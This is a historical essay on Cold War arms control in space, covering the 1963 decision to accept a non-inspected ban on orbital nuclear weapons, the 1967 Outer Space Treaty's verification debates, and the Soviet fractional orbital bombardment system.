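The timing counts against Starfish Prime as the main cause of the test ban. The United States had already proposed a ban covering the atmosphere, space and the sea in 1959 and again in 1961. Khrushchev kept rejecting the idea until late spring 1963, almost a year after the test. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Kennedy had begun secret exchanges with Khrushchev. In June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University, which Khrushchev praised as the best by a president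 since Roosevelt.

Both leaders also had older reasons to want a treaty. Fallout had alarmed the public since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Kennedy hoped to slow China's nuclear programme, and his negotiator Averell Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China politically.

American officials were still preparing for more tests that summer. On 21 June, less than seven weeks before the signing, Atomic Energy Commission chairman Glenn Seaborg spent the morning discussing proposed explosions for a 1964 atmospheric series, according to his *Office Diary* (1963).

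People who studied the damage also drew different lessons from it. Hess warned that larger explosions could create a radiation belt more than a thousand times as intense and close parts of space to astronauts for long periods, but he wanted small nuclear explosions in space to continue for research. The Air Force saw the damage as evidence that a nuclear explosion could destroy enemy satellites, and soon began an anti-satellite programme based on the tests.

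*The Province of All Mankind* argues that the fragility of satellites gave both sides ample reason to end tests in space. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that the accidental damage to satellites made such tests easier to give up once other events had made a treaty possible. The damage led Kennedy to protect Schirra's flight, and it may explain why the later American explosions were smaller and at lower altitudes.

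The plans for 1964 could provide a better test. If officials dropped large explosions in space from those plans before June 1963 and gave damage to satellites as the reason, the accident changed American policy without a treaty. If such explosions were still planned, the treaty probably mattered more. On the Soviet side, the most useful evidence would be records of why Khrushchev changed his mind that spring, and whether his advisers mentioned damage to satellites and danger to cosmonauts or only Cuba, China and fallout.

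## The 1963 decision to accept a ban without inspection

The test ban of August 1963 outlawed nuclear explosions in space but left the United States and the Soviet Union free to station bombs there. Ten months before signing it, the American government had decided that it could accept a promise not to station bombs in orbit, even if nobody inspected Soviet satellites, though in arms control talks American negotiators normally demanded inspection, which the Soviet Union normally refused.

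### From Canada's proposal to Kennedy's approval

By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had both said they were willing to keep nuclear weapons out of space, but only as part of "general and complete disarmament", a goal that one American official called "pie-in-the-sky". That spring Howard Green, Canada's foreign minister, proposed a separate ban at the disarmament talks in Geneva. His proposal surprised the Americans, whom he had not consulted (Buono 2025, *The Cosmic Bomb*, in *The Province of All Mankind*).

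On 26 May President Kennedy sent a directive, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), known as NSAM 156, to the heads of the departments and agencies concerned with space. He was concerned about satellite reconnaissance, the photographing of other countries from space, and the directive contains nothing about bombs in orbit. American diplomats were taking part in several negotiations on disarmament and space, and Kennedy wanted to be sure they did not agree to anything that would restrict the spy satellites or expose their secrets. He asked the State Department to organise a committee and report by 1 July.

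The National Reconnaissance Office's *NSAM 156 Committee Talking Paper* (1974) lists the committee's members, including Joseph Charyk, who directed the secret office in charge of the spy satellites, and officials from the CIA, the Defense Department, NASA and the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Kennedy had formed the committee mainly to protect reconnaissance, and its members considered Canada's proposal with that in mind.

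The committee at first advised American negotiators to firmly oppose a separate ban because the Canadian proposal included no inspection. Buono writes that Kennedy was ready to accept this advice but first asked whether the committee had considered a ban that each country would check with its own instruments. Such a ban would be declaratory, meaning a public promise of restraint without binding legal force or inspection. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official and the committee's executive secretary, answered that the idea had not received a "full appraisal".

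Kennedy wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a declaratory ban "might be in our interest" if the United States could get nothing better, and he asked whether it really had to insist on inspection in every area of disarmament.

On 27 September William Foster, the director of ACDA, sent Kennedy the views of the Committee of Principals, a group of senior officials who dealt with arms control. This time the committee recommended a declaratory ban. Kennedy approved it on 2 October in NSAM 192, a short memorandum signed by Kaysen (1962) of the White House staff. He also asked officials to tell him before they proposed the ban at the United Nations or anywhere else.

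The directive setting up the committee is dated 26 May 1962, six weeks before Starfish Prime, so the explosion cannot have been the reason for it. Kennedy questioned his civilian advisers' first answer, but after they studied the matter again, he approved their final recommendation in NSAM 192. The advisers he overruled in October were the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some later accounts are more dramatic than these records support. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, writes that Kennedy set up the committee in March 1962, while his government was dealing with Soviet propaganda about Starfish Prime, and later rejected its unanimous advice.

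### Why neither side wanted inspectors

The committee at first opposed a ban because there would be no inspection, but some of the officials involved did not want inspection either.

The United States accepted a ban without inspection mainly to keep its spy satellites secret. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran them, was itself secret until 1992. Any right to inspect Soviet satellites would have had to give the Soviets the same right, and Porteous reports that Defense Department officials feared what foreign inspectors might learn near American spacecraft. A Soviet engineer checking a spy satellite for a bomb would have found a camera and might have worked out what it could photograph.

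The committee also doubted that inspection would work. Examining a satellite before launch might be feasible, but the available instruments were not good enough to find a small warhead. Once a satellite was in orbit, the United States could not tell whether it carried a nuclear weapon. Kennedy therefore gave up inspections that his government could not yet carry out well and did not want for its own satellites.

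There is less evidence about the Soviet side. In September 1963 the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Garthoff that his government had been "very wary" of possible inspection. This fits Soviet resistance to inspectors in the test ban talks, where Khrushchev had feared that they would discover Soviet weakness. The Soviet Union also launched its satellites on rockets derived from its missiles, so inspectors at a launch site could have learned about the missiles too.

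These interests explain why demanding inspection amounted to refusing a ban. As long as the United States made inspection a condition, it could expect the Soviet Union to say no, and it would not have to open its own satellites to inspection.

### The Joint Chiefs' three objections

The Joint Chiefs thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles, and Buono lists three objections they made to a ban. NSAM 192 records that Kennedy had seen their comments but contains no reply to them, so the answers have to come from what officials said and did elsewhere.

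The Chiefs warned that a ban would hamper American military space programmes. But the ban covered only weapons of mass destruction, and the United States had no programme to put these into orbit. It could continue to use satellites for reconnaissance, communications and navigation. In October 1963 officials also checked whether a ban would apply to two projects for nuclear-powered rockets, ROVER and ORION. They agreed that it would not apply to ROVER. ORION, a plan to propel a spacecraft with a series of nuclear explosions, was already illegal under the test ban, and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, remarked that nobody took it seriously.

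Another objection was that the ban would set a precedent for arms control without inspection. Kennedy wrote in reply that declaratory agreements might suit "special cases", which left him free to demand inspection elsewhere, as he was still doing for a ban on underground tests. The Chiefs' position was also awkward, because by October 1963 they opposed accepting inspection for the orbital ban.

They were right, however, that it would not be the only exception. The test ban of August 1963 also relied on each side's own instruments. In 1969, according to the National Reconnaissance Office, the NSAM 156 Committee recommended that American diplomats speak only of "national means of verification" in arms talks, and the government took this position into SALT I, the first negotiations to limit the two countries' long-range missiles. Spy satellites had improved greatly by then, which may explain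 the change better than the precedent does.

The Chiefs' most serious objection was that the Soviet Union would gain a "free period" in which to develop an orbital weapon secretly, without fear that the United States would overtake it. Soviet engineers were already working on FOBS. But a promise not to put weapons in orbit still allowed American research on the ground, so the United States would fall behind only if it chose to stop work. ACDA added that the ban "would not relieve us of the necessity of defensive precautions", and the government took some in 1963.

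The Chiefs feared what the Soviet Union might do in secret under a ban, but ACDA thought that open competition between the two countries without one was also dangerous. In a report on the subject, it described a "multiplier effect" in which one country builds a weapon, its rival builds a defence, the first country modifies the weapon to get past the defence, and so on. If one side failed to find a defence in time, the nuclear balance could become less stable.

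### What each government told the other

Without inspection, a promise depends on whether the other side believes it. States signal their intentions to rivals through actions and statements, and a signal is more persuasive if it would be hard to fake. By this standard, most of the signals exchanged in 1962 and 1963 were weak.

On 27 August 1962, before he had approved the ban, Kennedy issued NSAM 183, which the Office of the Historian's *Volume Summary* describes as a call to explain and defend the American space programme at the United Nations. Officials were to argue that a military use of space could be peaceful rather than aggressive. A reconnaissance satellite was peaceful in this sense because it only observed, while a satellite carrying a bomb was aggressive. This distinction would be easier to defend if the United States followed it by giving up bombs in orbit.

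On 5 September 1962, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said in a speech in South Bend, Indiana, that the United States and the Soviet Union could both put nuclear weapons in orbit, but that doing so was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. The United States had no programme to do it. He argued that nothing would encourage a Soviet programme more than an American one, but that the United States would follow if the Soviet Union went ahead. A week later, in his Moon speech at Rice University, Kennedy said he wanted space to be a "sea of peace".

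The speeches were easy to make, and Kennedy could have reversed the policy at any time. The United States had also exploded a large bomb in space only two months earlier. But Soviet leaders did not have to rely on American goodwill to accept Gilpatric's argument that the weapon was a poor investment, because Soviet engineers could judge this from their own knowledge of rockets and orbits. His threat to match a Soviet deployment was also believable, because the United States had the rockets and warheads to carry it out.

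The speeches did not bring agreement that autumn. On 17 October 1962, the day after Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, Adrian Fisher of ACDA approached Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin about a ban on orbital bombs. They answered that any ban would have to accompany the removal of American bases in Europe and Asia, as the Soviet Union had demanded in the 1950s.

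After the crisis, State Department planners revived the proposed ban in a paper on what to negotiate with Moscow next, and Mexico presented a draft treaty in June 1963. The American offer was still essentially the one Kennedy had approved in October 1962, so the important change over the following year must have been on the Soviet side.

A private conversation in September 1963 may have helped. Usachev told Garthoff that his government was wary of inspection, and Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on it. Gromyko made his public offer soon afterwards, and Porteous gives Garthoff's initiative some of the credit. Speaking privately, Garthoff could address Moscow's concern without either government having to defend his remark in public.

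Another Soviet official later claimed a similar role. In October 1965, G. S. Stashevski of the Soviet Foreign Ministry reminded an American diplomat in New York of their private conversation about nuclear weapons in space two years earlier. According to the State Department (1965), he said he had passed the conversation on to senior policymakers in Moscow and believed it had contributed to the ban. The American had forgotten the conversation, and Stashevski had a reason to make it sound important, because he was using it to justify an unusual request for assurances about the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a planned American military space station.

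Both stories show that Soviet diplomats used informal contacts to find out what the Americans would accept, but not that the contacts changed Soviet policy. The United States had already shown, by signing the test ban in August, that it would accept some agreements without inspectors, so Garthoff may only have confirmed what Moscow suspected.

Gromyko opened the Soviet Union's speech to the General Assembly on 19 September by saying that the test ban and the end of the Cuban crisis had improved the international climate. He later offered the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and said his government was ready to agree "here and now". It would have been an odd moment for him to mention any military reasons for giving up the weapon.

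### The tacit bargain over spy satellites

The CIA had worried that Soviet negotiators would demand a ban on spy satellites in exchange for a ban on bombs in orbit. This would have been a bad trade for Washington, which depended on the satellites to count Soviet missiles and had no plan to orbit bombs. The Soviet Union had long treated overhead reconnaissance as a violation of its sovereignty. It shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and its diplomats denounced spy satellites at the United Nations.

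By the summer of 1963 these complaints had largely stopped. Buono says this was because the Soviet Union now had useful spy satellites of its own, and because its leaders were beginning to see that secrecy could hurt them, since Americans who could not see Soviet forces often overestimated them.

The two governments never wrote this understanding down. According to the National Reconnaissance Office, the United States had told the leaders of its NATO allies about the satellites in the summer of 1962 and said that it had to keep them "at all costs". But in February 1963 the NSAM 156 Committee advised against disclosing what the satellites could do. Washington avoided discussing its satellites in public and Moscow stopped denouncing them, so Soviet leaders never had to announce that they had changed their minds.

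Buono considers Soviet acceptance of spy satellites the greatest American gain from the episode. The Soviet Union may not have accepted them in return for the ban, since its attitude changed before the ban was agreed and having its own satellites was reason enough. But the United States would probably have refused the ban if Soviet diplomats had tied the two issues together, so their silence removed an obstacle, whether or not they meant it as a concession.

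According to *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, the ban also came about partly because the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid the political trouble that Soviet nuclear weapons constantly passing overhead would cause.

### The hedge against cheating

While American diplomats worked towards a ban, the government prepared in case it failed. The Cuban crisis had convinced military officials that they needed "technological insurance". In the spring of 1963 the NSAM 156 Committee drew up plans for responding to Soviet bombs in space. In August, the month of the test ban, Kennedy gave top priority to an Air Force anti-satellite weapon called Program 437.

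Porteous describes two such weapons, both of which used missiles with nuclear warheads:

- Program 505 used a modified Nike Zeus, a missile built for defence against ICBMs. It could reach satellites up to about 370 kilometres high and needed five hours to respond.
- Program 437 used the Thor, the type of rocket that had carried the Starfish Prime warhead. It needed 36 hours of tracking data before launch.

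These weapons offered some protection against bombs that stayed in orbit for weeks, since there would be time to track each one, but they would have been of little use against a bomb that the Soviet Union launched and brought down on the same day. American analysts had considered Soviet weapons at heights of 185 and 555 kilometres, and Program 505 could have reached only the lower ones. A nuclear explosion in orbit could also damage American satellites, as Starfish Prime had done.

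A third project, Program 922, would have sent a non-nuclear interceptor close to a suspicious satellite. Its planners considered adding detectors for nuclear material, which might have allowed direct checks for banned weapons. The government cut the funding as the Vietnam War changed its priorities, and the system never flew.

The hedge made the ban safer for the United States to accept, because the country would be at least partly prepared for a Soviet violation. It did little to reassure Moscow, since the same interceptors could attack ordinary Soviet satellites, and a Soviet planner who learned of them could reasonably have seen a threat. Still, the Soviet Union agreed to both the test ban and the orbital ban, neither of which prohibited keeping such weapons on the ground.

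### The meeting of 8 October 1963

Three weeks after Gromyko's speech, the Committee of Principals met to decide what form the ban should take. The State Department's record of the meeting lists 25 participants, including Rusk, Foster, Wiesner, Garthoff and representatives of the Joint Chiefs and the CIA.

Gromyko wanted something close to a formal agreement and had offered a draft joint declaration. Rusk had told him it looked too formal. The American government had demanded strict verification for years but was now asking for the looser arrangement.

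Its reasons were partly domestic. The Senate had approved the test ban only two weeks earlier, after three weeks of hearings and debate. Foster knew of concern in Congress that the administration was "rushing into something". Under Secretary George Ball, who had just spoken to Kennedy, reported that the president had doubts about anything resembling an executive agreement, an international commitment that a president makes without the Senate's approval. A United Nations General Assembly resolution would avoid the problem.

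Rusk also worried that a quick series of smaller deals with Moscow might create "the illusion of progress" while the two countries were still in conflict over Laos, Vietnam and Berlin. But he did not think the United States could avoid a resolution, and a colleague said that Mexico or Canada would probably introduce one if the superpowers did not. The participants therefore preferred to agree on a text with the Soviet Union first, so that the two countries could reject amendments together.

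When the officials then discussed what the ban would cover, the Joint Chiefs preferred the term "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons", because they hoped to keep the option of putting small nuclear weapons in orbit. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes these small weapons as anti-satellite weapons, but in the record of the meeting Wiesner speaks of defences against missiles. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department admitted that nobody had a clear idea why they needed the exception.

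Wiesner objected that no definition could separate twenty small defensive warheads from one large ICBM warhead if either could destroy a city. Rusk said the United States should not enter the arrangement unless it would answer "yes" to anyone who asked whether the term included all nuclear weapons. The Chiefs' representative, General Hamlett, agreed with Rusk.

Wiesner had another reason for refusing an exception. He expected the number of objects in orbit to stay fairly small, and said that 100 to 500 would be "a reason to worry". He warned that allowing states to orbit large numbers of nuclear-armed defence satellites would remove "the one check on the arrangement".

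Wiesner's check was to count satellites. Radar could not show what was inside one, so the United States might miss a single Soviet bomb. But it would notice if the Soviet Union launched the scores of satellites that American analysts thought necessary for a quick attack. Arms control specialists call a violation militarily significant if it is large enough to change the balance of forces. Wiesner was prepared to tolerate uncertainty about smaller violations if the United States could detect one of that size.

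Even in 1963, counting satellites might not have revealed a violation, because the 10 to 25 bombs that the analysts thought enough to threaten American cities might have passed for ordinary satellites. The United States could accept this risk because such a force would have added little to the existing threat from Soviet missiles. The method also depended on there being few objects in orbit. Porteous puts the number of satellites in orbit at 24 in mid-1962, compared with more than 48,600 tracked objects of all kinds in 2025.

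### The way out and the ladder

Because there would be no inspection, Foster wanted the United States to be able to review the arrangement and withdraw. Rusk suggested borrowing language from the test ban, which allowed a party to leave if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. He disliked a draft that mentioned "technological advance" as a reason for withdrawal, since it seemed to imply that the United States would put a weapon in orbit as soon as it had developed one. Fisher explained that the phrase was meant more for the possibility that the United States would later need additional assurance about Soviet behaviour.

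Nitze asked why a mere declaration of intentions needed a withdrawal clause. Fisher replied that it was desirable to have something on the public record. The State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, warned against following the test ban too closely, because the administration would then struggle to explain why it did not want a treaty. Rusk proposed milder wording, under which the United States would inform the General Assembly if extraordinary events forced it to change its view.

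The CIA's representative asked whether the Soviet Union would agree not to debate other uses of space. Rusk thought it would. Soviet officials seemed to be "tacitly accepting reconnaissance activities" and to be carrying out their own. The representative said this had been his agency's only problem, and the discussion moved on. The purpose of NSAM 156 had been to protect the spy satellites, and 16 months later that concern was no longer an obstacle to a ban.

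Near the end, Nitze suggested telling Congress that a resolution was not an obligation. Rusk advised against it because the Soviet Union would notice and could use the same argument. The United States had to assure Congress that it was not binding itself without leading Moscow to think the promise meant nothing. Rusk said that a General Assembly resolution was "nothing more" than that, but that the two countries were starting at the bottom of a ladder of obligations and would see how far up they went.

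The Office of the Historian's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8* gives the meeting's conclusions. The two governments would agree on the text of a resolution and make separate statements, which they would show each other in advance. The American statement would leave the United States free to reopen the question of verification and to withdraw if necessary. The ban would cover all nuclear weapons.

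Foster told the meeting on 8 October that the government might come back to a treaty "before we were through". The next day Kennedy told reporters that there was "no agreement" with the Soviet Union but that the two countries' views coincided, according to Real Time 1960s. He met Gromyko on 10 October. A week later the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation, a year to the day after Gromyko and Dobrynin had turned Fisher down. The resolution asked states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or help others do so.

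## The 1967 treaty and the Soviet system that tested it

In October 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk described Resolution 1884 to his colleagues as the bottom of a ladder of obligations. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the stronger obligation of a treaty three years later, mainly because their spacecraft were about to reach the Moon.

In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that the world would need a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies within a few years. Within six weeks, the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, State Department lawyers worried that astronauts might land before a binding rule stopped their governments from claiming territory there. President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, and the United States and the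 Soviet Union both submitted drafts in June.

The ban on bombs in orbit was easy to negotiate, because the drafters could take its wording from the resolution. Goldberg later recalled that the two sides already agreed on 80 per cent of the treaty when talks opened in July. They argued about access to bases on the Moon and about stations for tracking satellites. Soviet diplomats wanted any country that hosted an American tracking station to offer the same to the Soviet Union. Rusk answered that on those terms the two superpowers might be the only countries to sign. That autumn the Soviet side dropped the demand, and the Americans accepted Soviet conditions for visits to Moon bases.

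According to the Office of the Historian, Goldberg reported on 30 November that questions about the definition of outer space were still open. The negotiators announced agreement on 8 December without settling them. The treaty defines neither "outer space" nor "in orbit", and the lack of a definition for "in orbit" caused an argument within a year.

### A higher standard of proof

The 1967 treaty kept the ban's wording but made it legally binding. As The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* points out, the United States had no obligation to verify that Moscow was keeping a non-binding promise. But a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so American officials had to satisfy senators who could ask how the government would detect violations.

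The Johnson administration argued in a memo of 28 December 1966 that "a single weapon in space" would not upset the strategic balance. It reasoned that a useful system would need many weapons and a large organisation to support them, and that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme of that size. The United States therefore needed to know enough about Soviet activities in space to act before they produced a strategic advantage, and the administration was confident that it knew enough.

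Article IV forbids even one nuclear weapon in orbit, but the administration, like Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner in 1963, concentrated on militarily significant violations. It could therefore admit that a small breach might escape notice and still tell the Senate that it could monitor the treaty effectively.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less comfortable. A paper prepared for their chairman in September 1966 accepted the treaty but stated that the United States "does not now have the capability to verify" whether weapons of mass destruction were in orbit. The Chiefs were "seriously concerned" and wanted more work on verification. Their concern may have been partly about budgets, since The Space Review suggests they saw the treaty as a chance to argue for projects such as the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a planned military space station.

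The two sides disagreed less about the facts than these statements suggest. A government memo of February 1967 reported "very high confidence" of detecting a satellite launch but said that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. The Chiefs emphasised this difficulty, and the administration replied that one disguised weapon would not matter much.

### The Senate's questions

Senator John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky thought the first witnesses had said too little about security, so he asked the Foreign Relations Committee to call witnesses from the Pentagon. Cyrus Vance, the deputy defense secretary, and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified in public on 12 April 1967. The Congressional Record (1967) reprints their exchanges with Cooper.

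Vance admitted that the Soviet Union could secretly orbit "one or two or some very small number" of weapons. American instruments could not show whether a single satellite was armed. But he was certain that the United States would detect a militarily significant number, partly from the size of the satellites. When Cooper asked how many would worry him, Vance called the question difficult but said that ten or more certainly would.

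Wheeler agreed with Vance and added that he would rather rely on American instruments than have a right of inspection. Cooper told the Senate that he did not know all of Wheeler's reasons. One was probably to protect the spy satellites, a concern that had shaped the 1962 decision.

Cooper also asked what would happen if the United States suddenly found Soviet bombs in orbit. Wheeler did not think this would put the country at an immediate disadvantage. The United States had given up nothing it currently wanted, and it would not necessarily respond by orbiting its own bombs. His answer matters as much as the testimony about detection, because a government can tolerate late or imperfect warning of a weapon that would give its rival little advantage.

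On 25 April, the day of the vote, some senators were still uneasy. Gordon Allott of Colorado pointed out that the Soviet Union might launch ten weapons at once or within two or three days, and the United States would learn of them too late to prevent it. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina warned that Soviet leaders might value orbital bombs more highly than American officials did. He reminded the Senate that some policymakers had once thought putting missiles in Cuba would not be in Moscow's interest.

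Before Allott or Thurmond spoke, Cooper had told the Senate that the Soviet Union could orbit bombs with or without a treaty, and that the treaty would not change America's ability to detect them. This was true as long as the treaty did not make Washington complacent. Wheeler had warned that a treaty could produce "a sort of euphoria", and he intended to keep asking Congress for money to improve detection. Allott and Thurmond both voted for the treaty, which the Senate approved by 88 votes to 0.

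### A right to inspect the Moon

The Soviet Union required advance notice and reciprocity for visits to Moon bases. American negotiators had wanted access "at all times" and feared that if Soviet astronauts never visited an American base, Moscow might argue that reciprocity gave Americans no right to visit a Soviet one. The delegation accepted the wording because it believed any such evasion would be obvious.

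Neither government proposed similar visits to satellites. According to The Space Review, American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. Article X lets states ask to observe the flight of one another's space objects, but the states concerned must agree on the terms.

The right to inspect thus applied to a place where nobody had yet landed. NASA expected that even when astronauts did arrive, they could reach only sites near the Moon's equator and walk no more than half a mile from their spacecraft. Photographs from lunar orbit were more promising because they could show details a foot across anywhere on the surface.

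American lawyers tried to infer a right to inspect satellites in Earth orbit. A Pentagon memo of February 1967 argued that the treaty restricts only harmful interference with peaceful activities. By its reasoning, an inspector could examine a satellite carrying a bomb without restraint, because looking closely was not harmful and such a satellite was not peaceful. The second reason is circular, because an inspector would have to know that the satellite carried a bomb before relying on the right to find out.

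The State Department's legal adviser offered a more careful version in April. He reasoned that nothing in the treaty prohibited steps to discover a violation, and that any presumption against inspection would no longer hold if there were "strong reason to believe" that a satellite was armed. A state could first challenge the satellite's owner. If the reply did not remove its doubts, the state could take appropriate steps to protect itself, including under the right of self-defence.

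This reading kept the option of inspection open without requiring the United States to admit inspectors to its own satellites, though the Soviet Union could have used the same argument against Washington. The option had little practical value at the time. The Air Force had a system that could photograph satellites, but pictures of the outside would not reveal a well-disguised warhead. The Pentagon suggested sending crews from the Manned Orbiting Laboratory to inspect satellites, but the laboratory never flew. NASA also warned that a suspicious satellite might be booby-trapped.

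### How hard it is to hide many weapons

Simple probability shows why a large force is harder to hide than a single bomb. Suppose each hidden weapon has a chance *p* of discovery, and that finding or missing one has no effect on the chance of finding another. The chance that all *n* weapons escape is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives results for two values of *p*. Both values are illustrative, because the published testimony contains no estimate of the chance of finding one weapon.

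| Weapons in orbit | All escape if each has a 5% chance of discovery | All escape if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 25 | 28% | 78% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 80 | 2% | 45% |
| 200 | less than 0.01% | 13% |

If each weapon has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, a single weapon will go undetected 95 times in 100, but 40 weapons will all go undetected only about 13 times in 100. American analysts had estimated in 1963 that the Soviet Union would need 80 to 200 weapons to carry out a strike within an hour or two. At least one weapon in a force of that size would almost certainly be discovered.

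The argument is weaker for the 10 to 25 weapons that the same analysts thought could threaten cities. If there were ten, all of them would escape detection 60 per cent of the time. The United States would need a 26 per cent chance of identifying each weapon to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Vance could still be right that ten large, unexplained satellites would arouse suspicion, but that would not prove they carried bombs.

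The calculation also depends heavily on each weapon's chance of discovery being independent of the others'. Soviet engineers would probably have used one design, one type of rocket and one disguise for the whole force, so a disguise that fooled American radar once might fool it every time. Suppose the disguise is equally likely to be perfect or poor, and a poor one gives each weapon a 10 per cent chance of discovery. Each weapon's overall chance of discovery is still 5 per cent, but all 40 now escape about 51 times in 100 instead of 13, and even a force of thousands would escape half the time.

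A large force is easier to find than the formula implies. Its evenly spaced orbits form a pattern that a single satellite would not reveal. A spy or a reconnaissance satellite might also notice the factories, crews, launch pads or radio links it needs. Replacement launches provide more chances to detect it. The 1963 analysts expected a weapon orbiting at 185 kilometres to last about a week, so keeping ten there for a year would take roughly 520 launches. Weapons in higher orbits would need far fewer.

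The December 1966 memo relied more on this supporting activity than on repeated chances to identify a warhead. The activity was a reasonable basis for confidence about detecting a large force that the Soviet Union built up over months. It did not answer Allott, because discovery has to come early enough for the government to respond, and the formula does not include time.

### McNamara's announcement

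The first public test of the treaty came from a weapon meant to stay on the ground until war. *The Province of All Mankind* reports that the Soviet military successfully tested its fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS, two days before the treaty was signed in January 1967. On 3 November, 24 days after the treaty took effect, McNamara (1967) announced in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* that the Soviet Union was probably developing such a weapon and might have it in service during 1968. He could not yet rule out that the tests were for bringing ordinary spacecraft back to Earth.

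An ICBM climbs to about 800 miles, while the new weapon would fly in an orbit about 100 miles (160 kilometres) high. McNamara said its braking rocket would fire roughly three minutes and 500 miles before impact, and that nobody could determine the target until then. The weapon's flight could be up to ten minutes shorter than an ICBM's.

The low path shortened the warning time because ordinary radar cannot detect objects below the horizon. An object 800 miles up rises above a radar's horizon at a distance of some 3,700 kilometres, but one 100 miles up does so only at about 1,400 kilometres, which it covers in around three minutes. The weapon could also approach from the south, avoiding the northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System.

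To gain this advantage, the Soviet Union would have to accept a smaller payload and lower accuracy. McNamara estimated the warhead at one to three megatons, about the size of American missile warheads, but the same rocket could have carried a much bigger one as an ICBM. The payload was smaller partly because a warhead that falls 160 kilometres in three minutes has to descend at an average of almost 0.9 kilometres per second, which takes a powerful engine and a lot of propellant. McNamara considered the loss of accuracy far more important, because it made the weapon unsuitable for attacking Minuteman missiles in their silos.

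He thought its likely targets were the roughly 40 bases of the American bomber force. Bombers on alert needed about 15 minutes' warning to take off, so an attacker who denied them that warning could destroy them on the ground. An ICBM would work just as well against cities, because they could not be evacuated in ten minutes.

The United States responded with over-the-horizon radar, which bounces radio waves off the upper atmosphere and can detect a missile soon after launch. McNamara expected the system to be fully operational in February 1968 and to restore about 15 minutes of warning. One reporter predicted headlines about a "three-minute bomb". McNamara objected that these would mislead the public, since the three minutes were counted from the braking manoeuvre and the radar would have detected the missile much earlier.

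Reporters also asked whether the weapon could circle the Earth several times before coming down. McNamara said it could, but that this would expose it to attack, give more warning and break the treaty. By his account, the United States was watching a system that the Soviet Union could use to violate Article IV whenever it chose to arm the weapon and leave it in orbit.

### The dispute over its military value

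White House staff disagreed about whether FOBS was a poor weapon. Memos in the LBJ Library's *Further Thoughts on FOBS* record an argument between Robert Ginsburgh, an Air Force officer on the National Security Council staff, and Spurgeon Keeny, who handled arms control there.

Ginsburgh suggested on 8 November that the Soviet Union might use FOBS to "pin down" American missiles. Nuclear explosions above the missile fields could damage missiles as they rose, so commanders would have to keep them in their silos. American planners had imagined Soviet submarines starting such an attack with about 40 missiles. Slower ICBMs would then continue the explosions for about ten hours, until Soviet bombers arrived to destroy the silos. Using FOBS instead of the submarine missiles would avoid the unusual submarine movements that could reveal the plan.

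Keeny replied a week later that no Soviet planner could rely on this. The effect on any particular missile depended on small details of its design. An explosion every minute for ten hours would use about 600 warheads, a large part of the Soviet ICBM force, without directly damaging anything. Meanwhile all the American bombers would be on their way, and submarines carrying Polaris missiles could strike back.

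He also thought the new radar was already good. It had detected 105 of 109 launches, and in tests against a missile similar to FOBS it had detected 18 of 20 by day and 13 of 18 by night. By February, Pentagon engineers expected it to detect a single launch with 90 per cent confidence and multiple launches with very high confidence.

Ginsburgh was not persuaded. He wrote that strategic planners usually meant more than 97 per cent by "high confidence", and the night results came to only about 70 per cent. He now described a smaller opening attack of about 18 missiles, with one FOBS launch every two minutes for 35 minutes. Warning would be between 11 and 16 minutes, so some of the alert bombers would not get away in time.

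The night figures look better against an attack on that scale. If the radar misses 5 launches in 18 and each miss is independent, it misses three in a row only about 2 times in 100. But the radar depended on the upper atmosphere, and a disturbance there could make it miss every launch on the same night. Assuming independence therefore makes this estimate too favorable, as it does for the search for hidden bombs.

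Ginsburgh and Keeny disagreed less than their tone suggests. Ginsburgh conceded that a surprise attack would not normally attract Soviet leaders and that better radar and missiles should reduce the danger after mid-1970. His main point was that developing FOBS had not been "militarily irrational", while Keeny had shown that it was a bad basis for starting a war. Both claims can be true, because a weapon can be worth building if it forces a rival to buy new radars and worry about its own bombers.

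### Why Washington ruled it no violation

The American government eventually gave three reasons why the Soviet tests had not broken the treaty:

- There was no evidence that the test vehicles carried nuclear warheads, and Article IV forbids only objects that carry weapons of mass destruction.
- The vehicles came down before completing a full orbit.
- The treaty does not forbid states to develop or test a system that could carry nuclear weapons, or to deploy it on the ground.

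The Space Review attributes all three to McNamara's announcement, but in the transcript he gave only the second. He told reporters that the Soviet Union had agreed not to place warheads "in full orbit" and that this was a fractional orbit.

The word "full" does not appear in Article IV. State Department officials, who had received no advance notice of the announcement, objected privately that nothing in the treaty limited it to complete orbits. The Washington Post reported their irritation two days later. Edward Welsh, who ran the National Aeronautics and Space Council, a White House advisory body, made the same objection in writing. He wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if it is brought down early, and that one carrying a nuclear warhead would violate the treaty.

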